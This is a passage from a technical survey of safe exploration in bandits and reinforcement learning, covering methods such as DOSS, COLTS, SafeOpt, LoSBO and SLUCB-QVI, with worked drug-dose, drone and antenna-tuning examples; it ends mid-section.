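When the action set is a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, the best safe action lies at a corner, where at least d limits hold exactly in d dimensions. Some of these limits are known, such as the maximum dose of each drug in a combination, and others are unknown, such as the limit on side effects.

Chen and colleagues show that every DOSS action also lies on at least d limits, with each unknown limit moved to a position that the data still allow. There are finitely many ways to choose d limits, so the proof can count the rounds in which DOSS uses each combination. A wrong combination leads to a corner that either earns less than x* or breaks a limit, in each case by a fixed amount. DOSS can pick such a corner only while its uncertainty there exceeds the larger of the two gaps. Each such round therefore provides a lot of information,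 and the resulting regret grows only like log²T.

When DOSS picks the right combination, its action is still slightly wrong because it sets the unknown limits too far out. This error reduces safety but loses hardly any reward. Gangrade and colleagues bound the lost reward and violations in these rounds by a constant, ignoring violations smaller than a chosen precision. On a polytope, regret is therefore of order d²log²T, with a problem-dependent constant, while total violation can still grow like √T.

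If we ignore excesses smaller than some fixed ε, the remaining violation also grows only like log²T. In the dose example, the excess falls below 0.01 after about 2,300 rounds. A doctor who accepts an expected cost of 0.31 would count no violations after that.

### Why regret and violation cannot both be small

Chen and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which regret or total violation is at least of order √T. This holds even when every other corner is clearly worse than the best one, so that an algorithm given the limits could achieve logarithmic regret. The reason is that T noisy measurements cannot locate an unknown corner more precisely than about 1/√T.

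In the dose example with noise of 0.1, the estimate of μ still has a standard error of about 0.0017 after 10,000 measurements near a dose of 0.6, so the learner cannot reliably tell μ = 0.5 from μ = 0.5017. The best safe doses for these two values are 0.600 and 0.598, respectively. Any dose above 0.599 breaks the limit by at least 0.0005 if μ is 0.5017, and any dose below 0.599 loses at least 0.001 of benefit if μ is 0.5. At least half of the 10,000 rounds fall on one side of 0.599, so for one of the two values the learner accumulates a total of roughly 2.5 or more in limit violations or lost benefit.

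If the run is 100 times as long, the learner can detect a difference in μ that is ten times smaller. The loss per round also becomes ten times smaller, but it applies to 100 times as many rounds, so the total is ten times larger. This gives growth of order √T. (A learner that happened to give 0.6 in every round would lose nothing if μ were 0.5, but it would break the limit in the other problem.)

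The bound restricts only the larger of regret and violation, so a designer can choose which one to keep small. LC-LUCB has zero violation and regret of order √T. On a polytope, DOSS has much lower regret but a violation of order √T. Chen and colleagues argue that a cautious learner could not match this regret even if its designer tolerated small excesses, because it has to stay near its initial safe region for a long time. This is a good reason to prefer DOSS when small excesses over the limit are acceptable.

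Precision remains a problem even when the learner only has to identify the best safe policy at the end of the experiment. Das, Azize and Basu show in *Safely Optimal* that exact identification is statistically unstable.

### Versions that a computer can solve

DOSS is NP-hard to run in general because its possible set is not convex. The set is a union of polytopes, one for each set of costs the data allow. The usual relaxation requires solving 2d easier problems per round for a cautious method, but (2d)^(m+1) for DOSS with m unknown limits. With ten drugs (d = 10) and three limits (m = 3), DOSS has to solve 160,000 problems per round.

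Gangrade and Saligrama avoid this search by solving randomly perturbed problems, as in S-COLTS, using the same random vector to perturb the reward and all the costs. But without a known safe action, there may be no action that meets the limits under the perturbed costs.

E-COLTS prevents this with a small amount of forced exploration. It assumes the Slater condition, which means that some action satisfies the constraints with a positive margin s. Once the learner knows that action's constraint values precisely enough, the action also meets the perturbed limits. E-COLTS therefore plays some actions at random to reduce its uncertainty in every direction, and otherwise plays the solution of the perturbed problem.

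Its total violation is of order d^(3/2)√T. If the action with margin s earns g less than x*, regret is at most of order

(1 + g/s)·d^(3/2)√T + d/s⁴,

up to logarithms. The bound holds for every action with a positive margin, so the most favourable one determines it. LC-LUCB's bound depends in a similar way on the margin of its known safe action, which may be much smaller than the best margin available. The last term does not grow with T beyond logarithms, but it can dominate for a long time. If no action has a margin above 0.05, it is at least 160,000·d before constants.

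R-COLTS requires a safe action to exist but needs no margin. In each round it draws about log T random perturbations, solves the perturbed problem for each, and plays the solution with the highest perturbed reward. Each draw has at least a constant probability of being optimistic about x*, meaning that x* meets the perturbed limits and its perturbed reward is at least its true reward. If any draw is optimistic, its solution has a perturbed reward at least as high as the true reward of x*, and so does the action played, because its perturbed reward is the highest across the draws.

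The number of draws needed per round grows slowly with the length of the run because the probability that all of them fail falls exponentially with the number of draws. If each draw were optimistic with probability 0.1, about 160 draws per round would keep the chance of any round in a million having no optimistic draw below 5%. A run 100 times as long would need about 200 draws per round.

R-COLTS keeps both regret and total violation to order d^(3/2)√T. This is worse than the general DOSS bounds by a factor of √d, a modest loss given that R-COLTS replaces an NP-hard problem with a manageable number of convex ones. E-COLTS needs even less computation, solving one problem per round, but its regret bound is worse when every action is close to the limit. The published version concentrates on S-COLTS and R-COLTS, and Gangrade and Saligrama report that in its simulations their methods match or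 outperform earlier ones and scale to larger problems.

### Testing whether any safe action exists

All these guarantees assume that at least one action is safe. If none is, the right response is to redesign the treatment, not to look for the best dose. Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024) propose a test of whether a safe action exists in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*. The test estimates Γ, the largest safety margin of any action. If Γ is positive, a safe action exists, and if it is negative, every action breaks some limit by at least |Γ|.

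Γ is the margin of the safest action, and the learner does not know which action that is. With a single limit, the solution is to run an ordinary bandit algorithm that treats the observed margin τ − Cₜ as its reward. The algorithm gradually moves towards the safest action, and after t rounds the sum of its observed margins is

tΓ − (regret on the margin) − (accumulated noise in the costs).

The regret is about d√t and the noise about √t. The first term, tΓ, grows in proportion to t, so it eventually outweighs the other two, and the sum then has the same sign as Γ. This happens once t|Γ| is much larger than d√t, which means t is much larger than d²/Γ². For ten drugs, d²/Γ² is about 1,100 rounds with a margin of 0.3 and about 111,000 with a margin of 0.03, before constants and logarithms.

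The inverse square comes from the noise, so a better search cannot remove it. Even if the learner knew which action was safest, the average of t measurements would have an error of order 1/√t. To tell a margin of Γ from −Γ, the learner must reduce that error below |Γ|, which takes on the order of 1/Γ² measurements.

Searching for the safest action takes additional rounds. Gangrade and colleagues prove that a reliable test needs at least about d/Γ² rounds in the worst case. For example, if only one of d unrelated drugs is safe, the learner has to try many of them to find it. In earlier theory, the required number of rounds did not depend on d, because the analysis assumed an error probability δ so small that the log(1/δ) measurements needed for confidence outnumbered those needed for the search. With 100 drugs, δ would have to be much smaller than e⁻¹⁰⁰, which has no practical relevance.

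The test is harder with several limits because each action may break only one of them, and different actions may break different ones. The learner must therefore look for the action whose smallest margin across all limits is largest. Having m limits adds only a term of order d·log(m/δ)/Γ² to the number of rounds needed. The stopping rule uses bounds on the accumulated noise that hold in all rounds simultaneously, so checking the result after every round does not invalidate it.

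Testing is usually much faster than optimising because Γ depends on the safest action, whereas the best action often lies close to the limit. Gangrade and colleagues give the example of a company that hires online workers and sets a minimum quality standard. A few excellent workers quickly show that the standard is achievable. To get the most work done, the company may also need workers who barely meet the standard, and confirming that they do takes far more observations.

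### Finding a safe action before optimising

A positive test result shows that a safe action exists, but a zero-violation method needs a specific one. *Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm, FAST, that finds a safe action or detects that none exists. FAST perturbs the cost estimates with shared noise, as the COLTS methods do, and plays the action whose smallest margin is largest under the perturbed estimates.

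Let M be the largest safety margin available, called Γ in the feasibility test. FAST stops after about d³/(ε²M²) rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and returns an action whose margin is at least (1 − ε)M. The designer can set ε to 1/2, because starting with half the maximum margin worsens the later regret bound by only a constant factor.

The search itself can break the limits, with a total violation of order d³/|M|. To see why when M is positive, suppose that over n rounds the margins of the actions fall short of M by about √(d³n) in total, as is typical for Thompson sampling. Each unsafe action falls short by more than M, so there can be at most about d³/M² unsafe rounds, and their combined shortfall is at most about d³/M. Halving the safety margin therefore quadruples the number of search rounds needed but only doubles the bound on violation.

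After finding a safe action, the learner can pass it to a zero-violation method. Total violation then stays below a constant regardless of the run's length, and regret is of order d^(3/2)√T/M. This is consistent with the √T lower bound because regret still grows like √T. The combination protects later patients much better than DOSS, which may exceed the limit slightly for the whole run. But it needs a positive margin, and all the violations affect patients treated during the search.

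The same two-stage approach works in multi-step problems. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, cite FAST and describe a multi-step counterpart, CV-OPS. It finds a policy with at least half the largest available margin ρ, at a total violation of order 1/ρ⁴ in its dependence on the margin. (LSVI-AE, another multi-step algorithm, also does without a known safe action.)

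### Learning a limit where violations do no harm

In a simulation or a product trial, the learner may be able to break the limit without hurting anyone. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) describes a car manufacturer looking for the fastest controller that passengers find safe and comfortable. The manufacturer can calculate travel time, but needs human feedback to learn whether a controller is acceptable. The manufacturer can test any controller in a simulator, and only the one it recommends at the end must satisfy the constraint.

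In the dose example, a learner that stays at the initially certified dose of 0.3 needs about 1,000 rounds to certify a maximum dose of 0.5. If it could test a dose of 1 in a simulation with the same noise, it would need only about 80. Giving those 80 doses to real patients would produce a total violation of 16.

The freedom also makes it possible to learn about fixed-strength pills with unrelated effects, which a limit on every action rules out. If the learner may test every pill, the only question is how many tests it needs. Lindner and colleagues prove a lower bound that, for unrelated options and noise of scale R, is

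2R²·log(1/(2.4δ))·Σ 1/(distance from the limit)².

The sum covers the best safe option and every option with a higher reward. Suppose the best safe pill is 0.05 below the limit, and two more effective pills are 0.2 and 0.4 above it. With R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 18 tests, and the pill closest to the limit accounts for 17 of them. A less effective pill adds nothing, because the learner can reject it without knowing whether it is safe. (This works because Lindner and colleagues assume that the rewards are known.)

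Their algorithm, ACOL (Adaptive Constraint Learning), uses the same idea. It keeps a list of options that have a higher reward than the best certified option and that it has neither certified nor ruled out. It tests the most uncertain options on this list in batches and stops when the list is empty. In the worst case, the number of tests it needs nearly matches the lower bound.

In synthetic experiments, ACOL performed about as well as an oracle that used the true constraint to choose its tests. In a driving simulation, it needed significantly fewer tests than the alternatives. Lindner and colleagues also used the simulation to compare learning the driving rules as constraints with adding them to the reward as penalties. When three vehicles blocked the road, the controller with penalties tried to drive through them to maintain its speed, while the controller with constraints stopped.

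## Safety limits that are not linear

The linear methods can certify an untried dose as safe because a measurement at one dose gives information about the others. Many physical systems are not linear. A drone, for example, may fly well over a range of controller settings and become unstable just beyond it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) proposes SafeOpt, which instead assumes that similar actions have similar effects. SafeOpt starts with a seed set of one or more actions known to be safe and expands it to nearby actions.

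A single unknown function f serves as both the reward and the safety measure. The learner looks for the action with the highest f(x), and every action it tests must satisfy f(x) ≥ h for a known threshold h. (In the earlier notation, the expected cost is −f(x) and the limit τ is −h.) One application is therapy for spinal cord injuries, where f is the muscle activity produced by a pattern of electrical stimulation. Later versions use separate functions for the reward and each limit, and certify an action only if it meets every limit.

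### An estimate and an uncertainty for every action

SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every action, including untested ones. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which describes how closely the values of f at x and x′ should be related. After t tests with results y, the model gives

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x).

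Here K contains the kernel values for all pairs of tested actions, the vector k(x) contains those between x and each tested action, and s² is the noise variance. With the kernel xᵀx′ and λ = s², the estimate equals the regularised least-squares estimate for linear bandits.

A common choice for other problems is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two actions measured in length scales. A length scale is the designer's guess at the distance over which f changes substantially. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a single test returns 2. The estimate at the tested action is then 1.98 ± 0.10. One length scale away it is 1.20 ± 0.80, and three length scales away it is 0.02 ± 1.00, almost the same as before the test.

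The learner multiplies σ(x) by a factor β to get a confidence interval, μ(x) ± βσ(x). Safety depends on choosing β large enough.

### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much f can change per unit of distance. At the start of each round the learner updates the interval for every action. It keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals, so the lower bound l(x) never falls and the upper bound u(x) never rises. It then certifies any action x′ for which

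l(x) − L·(distance from x to x′) ≥ h

for some action x that it has already certified.

Within the certified set, the learner considers two groups of actions. Possible maximisers are those whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set, so any of them could be the best certified action. Possible expanders are actions x that could let the learner certify a new action if f(x) were as high as u(x). The learner tests whichever action in either group has the widest interval.

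For example, a stimulation device has five settings: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 milliamps (mA). The muscle response must be at least h = 1, and it can change by at most L = 2 per mA. The true responses, which the learner doesn't know, are 2.5, 3.8, 2.8, 0.9 and 4.6. The seed set contains 1 and 2 mA, and earlier tests have narrowed the intervals for their responses to 2.0–3.0 and 2.2–4.6.

The learner cannot yet certify 3 mA, because if the response at 2 mA is 2.2, the response at 3 mA could be as low as 0.2. Both seed settings are possible maximisers, since both upper bounds exceed 2.2. Only 2 mA is a possible expander, because if its response were 4.6, the response at 3 mA would be at least 2.6. The 2 mA setting also has the wider interval, so the learner tests it.

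The result narrows the interval at 2 mA to 3.3–4.1. The response at 3 mA must now be at least 3.3 − 2 = 1.3, so the learner certifies that setting as safe without having tried it. The learner can also rule out 1 mA as the best setting, because its response is at most 3.0 and the response at 2 mA is at least 3.3.

### Which actions the learner can reach

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action SafeOpt tests is safe and the learner eventually finds an action within ε of the best reachable one. An action is reachable if the learner can get to it from the seed set through a chain of certifications, each based on knowing f to within ε. The number of tests needed is of order

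β²·γ·(number of reachable actions)/ε²,

where γ measures how much information the tests can provide about f. Halving ε therefore takes at least four times as many tests. The proof uses the fact that uncertainty keeps shrinking while the certified set stays the same. Once it is small enough, either the set grows or the learner has already certified everything it can reach.

In the example, the learner can reach only 1, 2 and 3 mA. Even an exact measurement of the response at 3 mA, which is 2.8, would guarantee only 0.8 at 4 mA. The learner therefore settles on 2 mA, where the response is 3.8, and never tries 6 mA, where it would be 4.6.

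Since 4 mA is unsafe, testing below 4 mA cannot certify 6 mA. To certify 6 mA from 2 mA, the learner would need a response of at least 1 + 2·4 = 9 at 2 mA. But then the response at 4 mA would be at least 5, and 4 mA would be safe. Any action that could certify the far side of a gap would also certify the gap itself. A safe action can be out of reach even without a gap. If the response at 4 mA were 1.5, that setting would be safe, but the learner still couldn't certify it from 3 mA.

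Linear problems avoid this difficulty because a linear cost cannot rise above the limit between two safe actions, so in a star-convex set a safe path leads from the known safe action to every other safe action. With a nonlinear function, the learner needs information from elsewhere, such as a seed on the other side of the gap. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt to search for globally optimal safe policies for robots.

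SafeOpt's guarantee also differs from a regret bound. It limits the number of tests before the learner finds a good action, judged only against the best reachable one, but it doesn't limit the reward lost along the way. SafeOpt may repeatedly test a poor action because the results could show that a better one is safe. This makes sense when engineers tune a machine for a while and then use the best setting for years, but less sense when every test is a patient's treatment. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) studies the regret version of the problem.

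Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a greedier rule, Safe-UCB, which tests the certified action with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, with 100 starting points for each and 100 tests per run, SafeOpt found better actions on average because Safe-UCB sometimes did not test low-reward actions at the edge of the certified set that would have led to better ones. They also compared the rules on recordings of 351 stimulations in 126 configurations from rats with spinal cord injuries. Both rules explored a large part of the reachable set, whereas an algorithm with no safety rule soon chose configurations below the threshold.

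### Tuning a drone and a radio network

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They adjusted two numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts to position errors and to the drone's velocity. In each test the drone had to move one metre and settle within five seconds. The learner chose from 10,000 combinations of the two numbers, including some that would certainly cause a crash, and started from one that was stable but slow.

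The safety rule set a minimum performance, because an unstable drone performs very badly. Berkenkamp and colleagues placed the minimum slightly below the initial controller's performance, since otherwise the learner could not have certified any nearby settings as safe. The first few tests stayed close to the starting point, later ones expanded the certified set, and the last ones concentrated around the best combination of settings. After 30 tests the drone responded quickly and smoothly, and no test fell below the minimum. An ordinary Gaussian process algorithm would have begun with an unstable controller.

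The 30 tests show that the method can work on real hardware, but they are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the tests were independent, a true failure rate of nearly 10% would be compatible with seeing no failures in 30.

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, Ericsson Research, 2026) applies SafeOpt to mobile networks. The learner adjusts an antenna's tilt or beam width while keeping enough users covered. Each test in a live network may take a day, so the paper's algorithm, CoSBO, starts with ten data points from the most similar antenna elsewhere. The model treats these points as less reliable than measurements from the antenna being tuned.

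The simulations covered 15 networks, with ten starting points each and up to 60 tests per run. With data from a similar antenna, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven tests earlier than SafeOpt, which would save about a week. The difference was small for beam width, and data from a dissimilar antenna had no noticeable effect.

In one run, the borrowed data gave the learner three separate safe regions to explore, so it could cross gaps that would have stopped SafeOpt. But borrowing data weakens the safety argument, because a setting that is safe for one antenna may not be safe for another, and SafeOpt's theorem covers only measurements of the function that the learner is optimising.

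### The guess inside the guarantee

The theorem requires β to be large enough for the intervals to contain f at every action and in every round. Sui and colleagues give the formula

β² = 2B + 300·γ·log³(t/δ),

where B is an upper bound on the complexity of f. Even with γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is at least 211 after ten tests. With σ = 0.2 at 2 mA, the interval in the muscle example would be ±42, and the learner would certify nothing.

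Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2 instead. They also dropped the Lipschitz constant and certified an action whenever its own lower bound was high enough, so safety depended entirely on β and the kernel. They chose the kernel's length scale and other settings by judgement. Castell Blasco and Bouton also set β = 2, but their formula uses √β, so their intervals are only ±1.4σ if their code follows the formula.

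Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt they know of uses a heuristic of this kind and therefore loses the guarantee. For a normally distributed quantity, ±2σ gives 95% confidence at one action in one round, but the drone experiment had 10,000 candidate actions and 30 rounds. The 95% is also an average over all functions plausible under the model, while a real drone has one fixed function that may be unusual. Numerical experiments by Fiedler and colleagues show that the true function can fall outside such intervals even in fairly easy problems.

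Better formulas remove part of the problem. One of those they review is

β = ‖f‖ + R·√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))),

where R bounds the scale of the noise. For R = 1, γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is only about 3.2. Fiedler and colleagues use a related formula that the learner can calculate from its data, and call the resulting algorithm Real-β-SafeOpt. It keeps the guarantee as long as the learner knows an upper bound on ‖f‖.

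This quantity, the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel, measures how large and how uneven the function is. With the kernel exp(−d²/2), a function that equals 1 at one action and −1 at another has a norm of at least about 1.4 if the actions are far apart, 2.3 if they are one length scale apart, and 10 if they are a fifth of a length scale apart. To bound the norm, an engineer would need to know how sharply performance can change between untested settings.

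Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that ordinary engineering knowledge cannot currently provide such a bound. When they gave the algorithm a bound that was too small, it often violated the safety limit.

No finite set of tests can rule out a narrow dip between two tested actions. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) studies how to estimate the RKHS norm from samples, but any such estimate needs some assumption about how the function behaves between the samples.

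The choice of β matters even in the small example. The interval of 3.3–4.1 at 2 mA comes from an estimate of 3.7 with σ = 0.2 and β = 2. If a valid interval required β = 5, the lower bound would be 2.7, and the learner could guarantee only 0.7 at 3 mA. It would then have tested 3 mA without sufficient evidence, and the setting would have been safe only by luck.

### Safety from the Lipschitz constant alone

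Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which uses the Gaussian process only to decide which certified action to test. For safety it relies on L and on a number E that the noise never exceeds. After a result y at x, the learner certifies every x′ with

y − E − L·(distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

If the result at 2 mA is 3.7 and E is 0.5, the response there is at least 3.2, so the response at 3 mA is at least 1.2. The learner can certify 3 mA for any value of β, and β now affects only how quickly it finds a good action. In simulations, LoSBO performed well compared with other SafeOpt variants.

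This approach suits control engineering, where engineers can sometimes derive L from physics or a detailed simulation. But underestimating L is dangerous. If the learner in the example assumed L = 1 instead of 2, it would conclude from a response of 3.2 at 2 mA that the response at 4 mA is at least 1.2. The true response is 0.9, so the next test could be unsafe. A loose bound on the noise makes the learner too cautious instead. With E = 1, it could not certify 3 mA as safe from this result. Repeating the test would help only if it gave a higher reading, because the rule does not average results.

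Like SafeOpt, LoSBO has to check a grid of actions. A grid with 100 values for each controller setting has 10,000 points for two settings, but a trillion for six. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB replaces the grid with a local search from many starting points.

### Bounds from simulated noise and simulated functions

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) addresses another assumption of most methods, that extreme noise is rare and that noise has the same scale for every action. Radar readings and network delays often violate this assumption. The learner draws many samples from a model of the noise and uses the largest as a bound. For one function, 459 samples give 99% confidence that new noise exceeds the bound with a probability of at most 1%. To maintain that confidence across all rounds, the learner draws more samples over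 time, such as 966 in round ten. The learner must still know the norm of f, so the method doesn't resolve the objection of Fiedler and colleagues.

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, avoid bounding the norm or the Lipschitz constant, which they point out is usually unknown too. Instead, the designer supplies a random model that can generate whole functions, including ones with sudden jumps. In each round, the learner generates many functions that fit the data and uses their lowest and highest values at each action as its bounds.

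The method was tested on a real Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm that has to keep a freely swinging rod upright. After 20 rounds the controller was significantly better than the initial one, and no test had violated a safety limit.

The number of sampled functions required grows with the number of actions. For five actions and one function, the basic theorem requires about 370 samples for 99% confidence that the bounds fail with probability at most 5%. For a grid of 10,000 actions, it requires about 400,000 samples per round, although a refined version can reduce this. Like SEGE's guarantee, the theorem applies only to each round separately.

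More importantly, the guarantee assumes that the real function behaves like another draw from the designer's model. If the model never generates a narrow dip, the bounds will not allow for one. Instead of guessing a norm, the designer has to guess what kinds of function are plausible. Expert knowledge helps more with this guess than with guessing a norm, but the guess is just as hard to verify with data.

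### Accepting a fixed rate of violations

Online calibration does not need a correct model of f, but it also does not guarantee zero violations. The learner adjusts β according to how often it has broken the limit. A method of this kind by Zhang and colleagues keeps the share of unsafe tests at or below a chosen level α. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) builds on that method.

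The learner keeps a score that rises after a violation and falls slightly after a safe test. It sets β so that a normal variable falls within β standard deviations of its mean with probability equal to the score. For 100 tests with α = 0.05, the score could start at 0, rise by 0.97 after each violation and fall by 0.03 after each safe test. After one violation, β jumps from 0 to about 2.2. If a second violation soon follows, the score exceeds 1, β becomes infinite, and the learner can use only the seed set until the score falls below 1. This rule limits the total to five violations, even if the Gaussian process is badly wrong.

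The limit applies to the number of violations, not their size, so a slight excess counts the same as a disastrous one. This may be acceptable for film recommendations, one of Avery and colleagues' tests, but not for a drone that a single crash would destroy.

Avery and colleagues' own contribution concerns trials in which a new treatment must not be much worse than standard care. When a patient receives the new treatment, the learner can't observe how standard care would have worked, so it can't directly check whether it has broken the limit. They use data from earlier patients to calculate an upper bound on the outcome under standard care, and compare the new treatment with that bound. The bound can also be wrong, so they lower the permitted violation rate to compensate. In their blood pressure trial example, α is 0.01, which would still allow ten violations among 1,000 patients.

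## A limit on every action in a multi-step problem

In every problem so far, an action affected only the reward and cost of its own round. Many treatments take several visits, though, and the dose at one visit changes the patient's condition at the next. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such problems. In state s the learner chooses an action x, receives a reward and moves to a random next state whose distribution depends on s and x. A run consists of K episodes of H steps each, so the learner takes T = KH actions.

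The hard constraint stays the same: at every step, the expected cost of the chosen action in the current state must be at most τ. But the worth of an action now includes the states it leads to. The value Vₕ(s) of a policy is the total reward it can expect from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s. Qₕ(s, x) is the same total if the learner first takes action x. For the best safe policy,

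At step h, the value of taking action x in state s, Q*ₕ(s, x), is the reward of x plus the average of V*ₕ₊₁ over the next states. The value of the state itself, V*ₕ(s), is the largest Q*ₕ(s, x) among the safe actions.

A learner that knew the rewards, costs and probabilities could calculate these values backwards from the last step. The limit changes this calculation only by excluding unsafe actions from the maximum in each state. Regret is the best safe policy's value at the first step minus that of the learner's policy, summed over episodes.

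Suppose the patient in the dose example comes for two visits. For an ill patient, a dose x has benefit x and expected side effects of 0.5x, so with τ = 0.3 the best safe dose is again 0.6. The first dose also raises the probability that the patient is well by the second visit, from 0.2 with no dose to 0.8 with a full dose. A well patient needs no treatment and contributes a reward of 1. The value of a first dose x is then

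x + (0.2 + 0.6x)·1 + (0.8 − 0.6x)·0.6 = 0.68 + 1.24x,

which is 1.42 at a dose of 0.6. If the learner can certify only 0.5 at both visits, it earns 1.25. The loss of 0.17 per patient is more than the 0.1 lost at the first visit alone, because fewer patients recover and those who are still ill again receive too little.

### Estimating values by least squares

With many states, the learner cannot estimate each value separately. A linear MDP solves this with a known vector φ(s, x) of d features for each state s and action x. At step h, the expected reward is θₕᵀφ(s, x), the expected cost is μₕᵀφ(s, x), and the probability of each next state is also linear in φ(s, x). In the example, φ is (1 − x, x, 0) for an ill patient and (0, 0, 1) for a well one. The expected benefit, expected side effects and chance of recovery with a half dose are therefore halfway between those with no dose and those with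 a full dose.

In a linear MDP, Qₕ is linear in the features too, for every policy. The average value of the next state is a weighted sum of the transition probabilities, which are linear in φ. The first-visit value above, for example, has weights of 0.68 on 1 − x and 1.92 on x. The learner therefore needs to estimate only one vector of d weights per step.

LSVI-UCB, which Jin and colleagues proposed in 2020 for problems without a safety limit, does this by least-squares value iteration. Before each episode, the learner works backwards from step H. For step h it goes through all earlier episodes and adds the reward observed at that step to its current estimate of the value of the state that followed. It then fits weights q̂ₕ that predict these totals from the features, and sets

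Q̂ₕ(s, x) = min{ q̂ₕᵀφ(s, x) + β·√(φ(s, x)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s, x)), H }.

The matrix Λₕ records past exploration at step h, as Vₜ did for bandits, and the second term makes the estimate optimistic. The learner takes the largest Q̂ₕ(s, x) in each state as the estimated value V̂ₕ(s) and uses it to fit step h − 1. During the episode, the learner plays the action with the highest Q̂ₕ in each state.

### Certified actions in every state

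*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) adds the limit on every action. Its algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, combines LSVI-UCB with the approach of LC-LUCB. It assumes that in every state s the learner knows a safe action x₀(s) and its cost c₀(s), which is below τ. The learner needs a safe action for each state because it doesn't choose which states it enters. The features available in each state must also form a star-convex set around those of x₀(s).

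The learner builds a certified set for each state the way LC-LUCB does. All states share μₕ, so costs observed in one state help certify actions in others, including states the learner has never visited.

The best safe action may again be missing from the certified set, and SLUCB-QVI again compensates with wider intervals for the reward side. It multiplies the bonus in Q̂ₕ by

κₕ(s) = 1 + 2H/(τ − c₀(s)).

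Like the proof for LC-LUCB, this proof follows the segment from x₀(s) to the best safe action, but it uses that action's true value Q* instead of its reward. Optimism holds if (κ − 1)(τ − c₀) ≥ 2Q*. Since Q* is at most H, the formula for κ gives a large enough value.

This argument covers one step and assumes that the estimated values for the next step are already optimistic. Amani and colleagues therefore apply it backwards from the end of the episode. After step H, the estimated and true values are both zero. If V̂ₕ₊₁ is at least V*ₕ₊₁ in every state, then by this argument V̂ₕ is at least V*ₕ in every state, so the estimates are optimistic at every step.

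SLUCB-QVI's widening factor κ has H where LC-LUCB's has 1 − r₀, because stopping short of the best action now risks the reward of all remaining steps. With a safety margin of 0.2 and r₀ = 0.5, LC-LUCB's factor is 6. With the same margin, SLUCB-QVI's is 31 for episodes of three steps and 101 for ten. A good safe action does not reduce κ, because the proof sets its value to zero.

### What the regret bound says about short runs

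With high probability, SLUCB-QVI never breaks the limit. Its stated regret is of order

κ·√(d³H³T),

up to logarithms, where κ is the largest κₕ(s) over all states and steps. (The proof of this bound contains a mistake, discussed below, but a corrected version has a similar form.) LSVI-UCB has the same bound without κ, so κ measures the price of safety. The state with the smallest safety margin determines it, even if the learner hardly ever visits that state. The notation also hides some of the dependence on H. Since κ is roughly proportional to H and T = KH, regret grows like H³√K.

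The learner can lose at most H per episode, so the bound is informative only if it is below HK. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this requires more than κ²d³H² episodes. Amani and colleagues ran their main simulation with d = 5, H = 3 and τ = 0.5. Costs are never negative, so the safety margin is at most 0.5 and κ is at least 13. With these values, the bound is informative only after about 190,000 episodes, but the simulation had 10,000.

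In that simulation, the actions in each state formed 100 line segments from the safe action, which keeps the search for the best certified action manageable. Averaged over 20 runs, LSVI-UCB earned more reward than SLUCB-QVI when given the true cost vector, as expected. Amani and colleagues also ran LSVI-UCB without it, subtracting a penalty proportional to the cost from the reward. Larger penalties led to fewer violations and lower rewards, while SLUCB-QVI had no violations. However, they tuned β in their experiments, and as with SafeOpt, the theorem's guarantee does not cover a tuned β.

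If the costs c₀(s) are unknown, the learner can estimate them by playing the safe action at first. Amani and colleagues show that this takes between 16·log K/(τ − c₀)² and 64·log K/(τ − c₀)² plays for each state and step. With K = 10,000 and a margin of 0.2, even the lower figure is about 3,700 plays. In a problem with many states, the learner may never visit any one state that often.

The paper also includes a randomised version, RSLUCB-QVI, which draws the action at each step from a probability distribution and limits only the average cost under that distribution. As with OPLB, this removes the need for star-convex sets. The stated regret has the same order.

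Amani and colleagues tested RSLUCB-QVI on Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid with dangerous squares. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.05. Each move's probability of ending on a dangerous square must be at most 0.1. RSLUCB-QVI performed about as well as CISR, a method in which a teacher intervenes to prevent unsafe actions, with episodes of 1,000 steps instead of 10,000. But the reward in this test was 1 for moving to the square nearest the goal and 0.01 for any other move, so the agent had little need to plan ahead.

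The test also shows how risk can build up over an episode. Walking past a dangerous square has a cost of 0.05, well within the limit. An agent that does this ten times has a 40% chance of ending up on a dangerous square. A designer who wants to limit the risk of the whole episode must account for the number of steps when choosing τ.

### Counting the possible value functions

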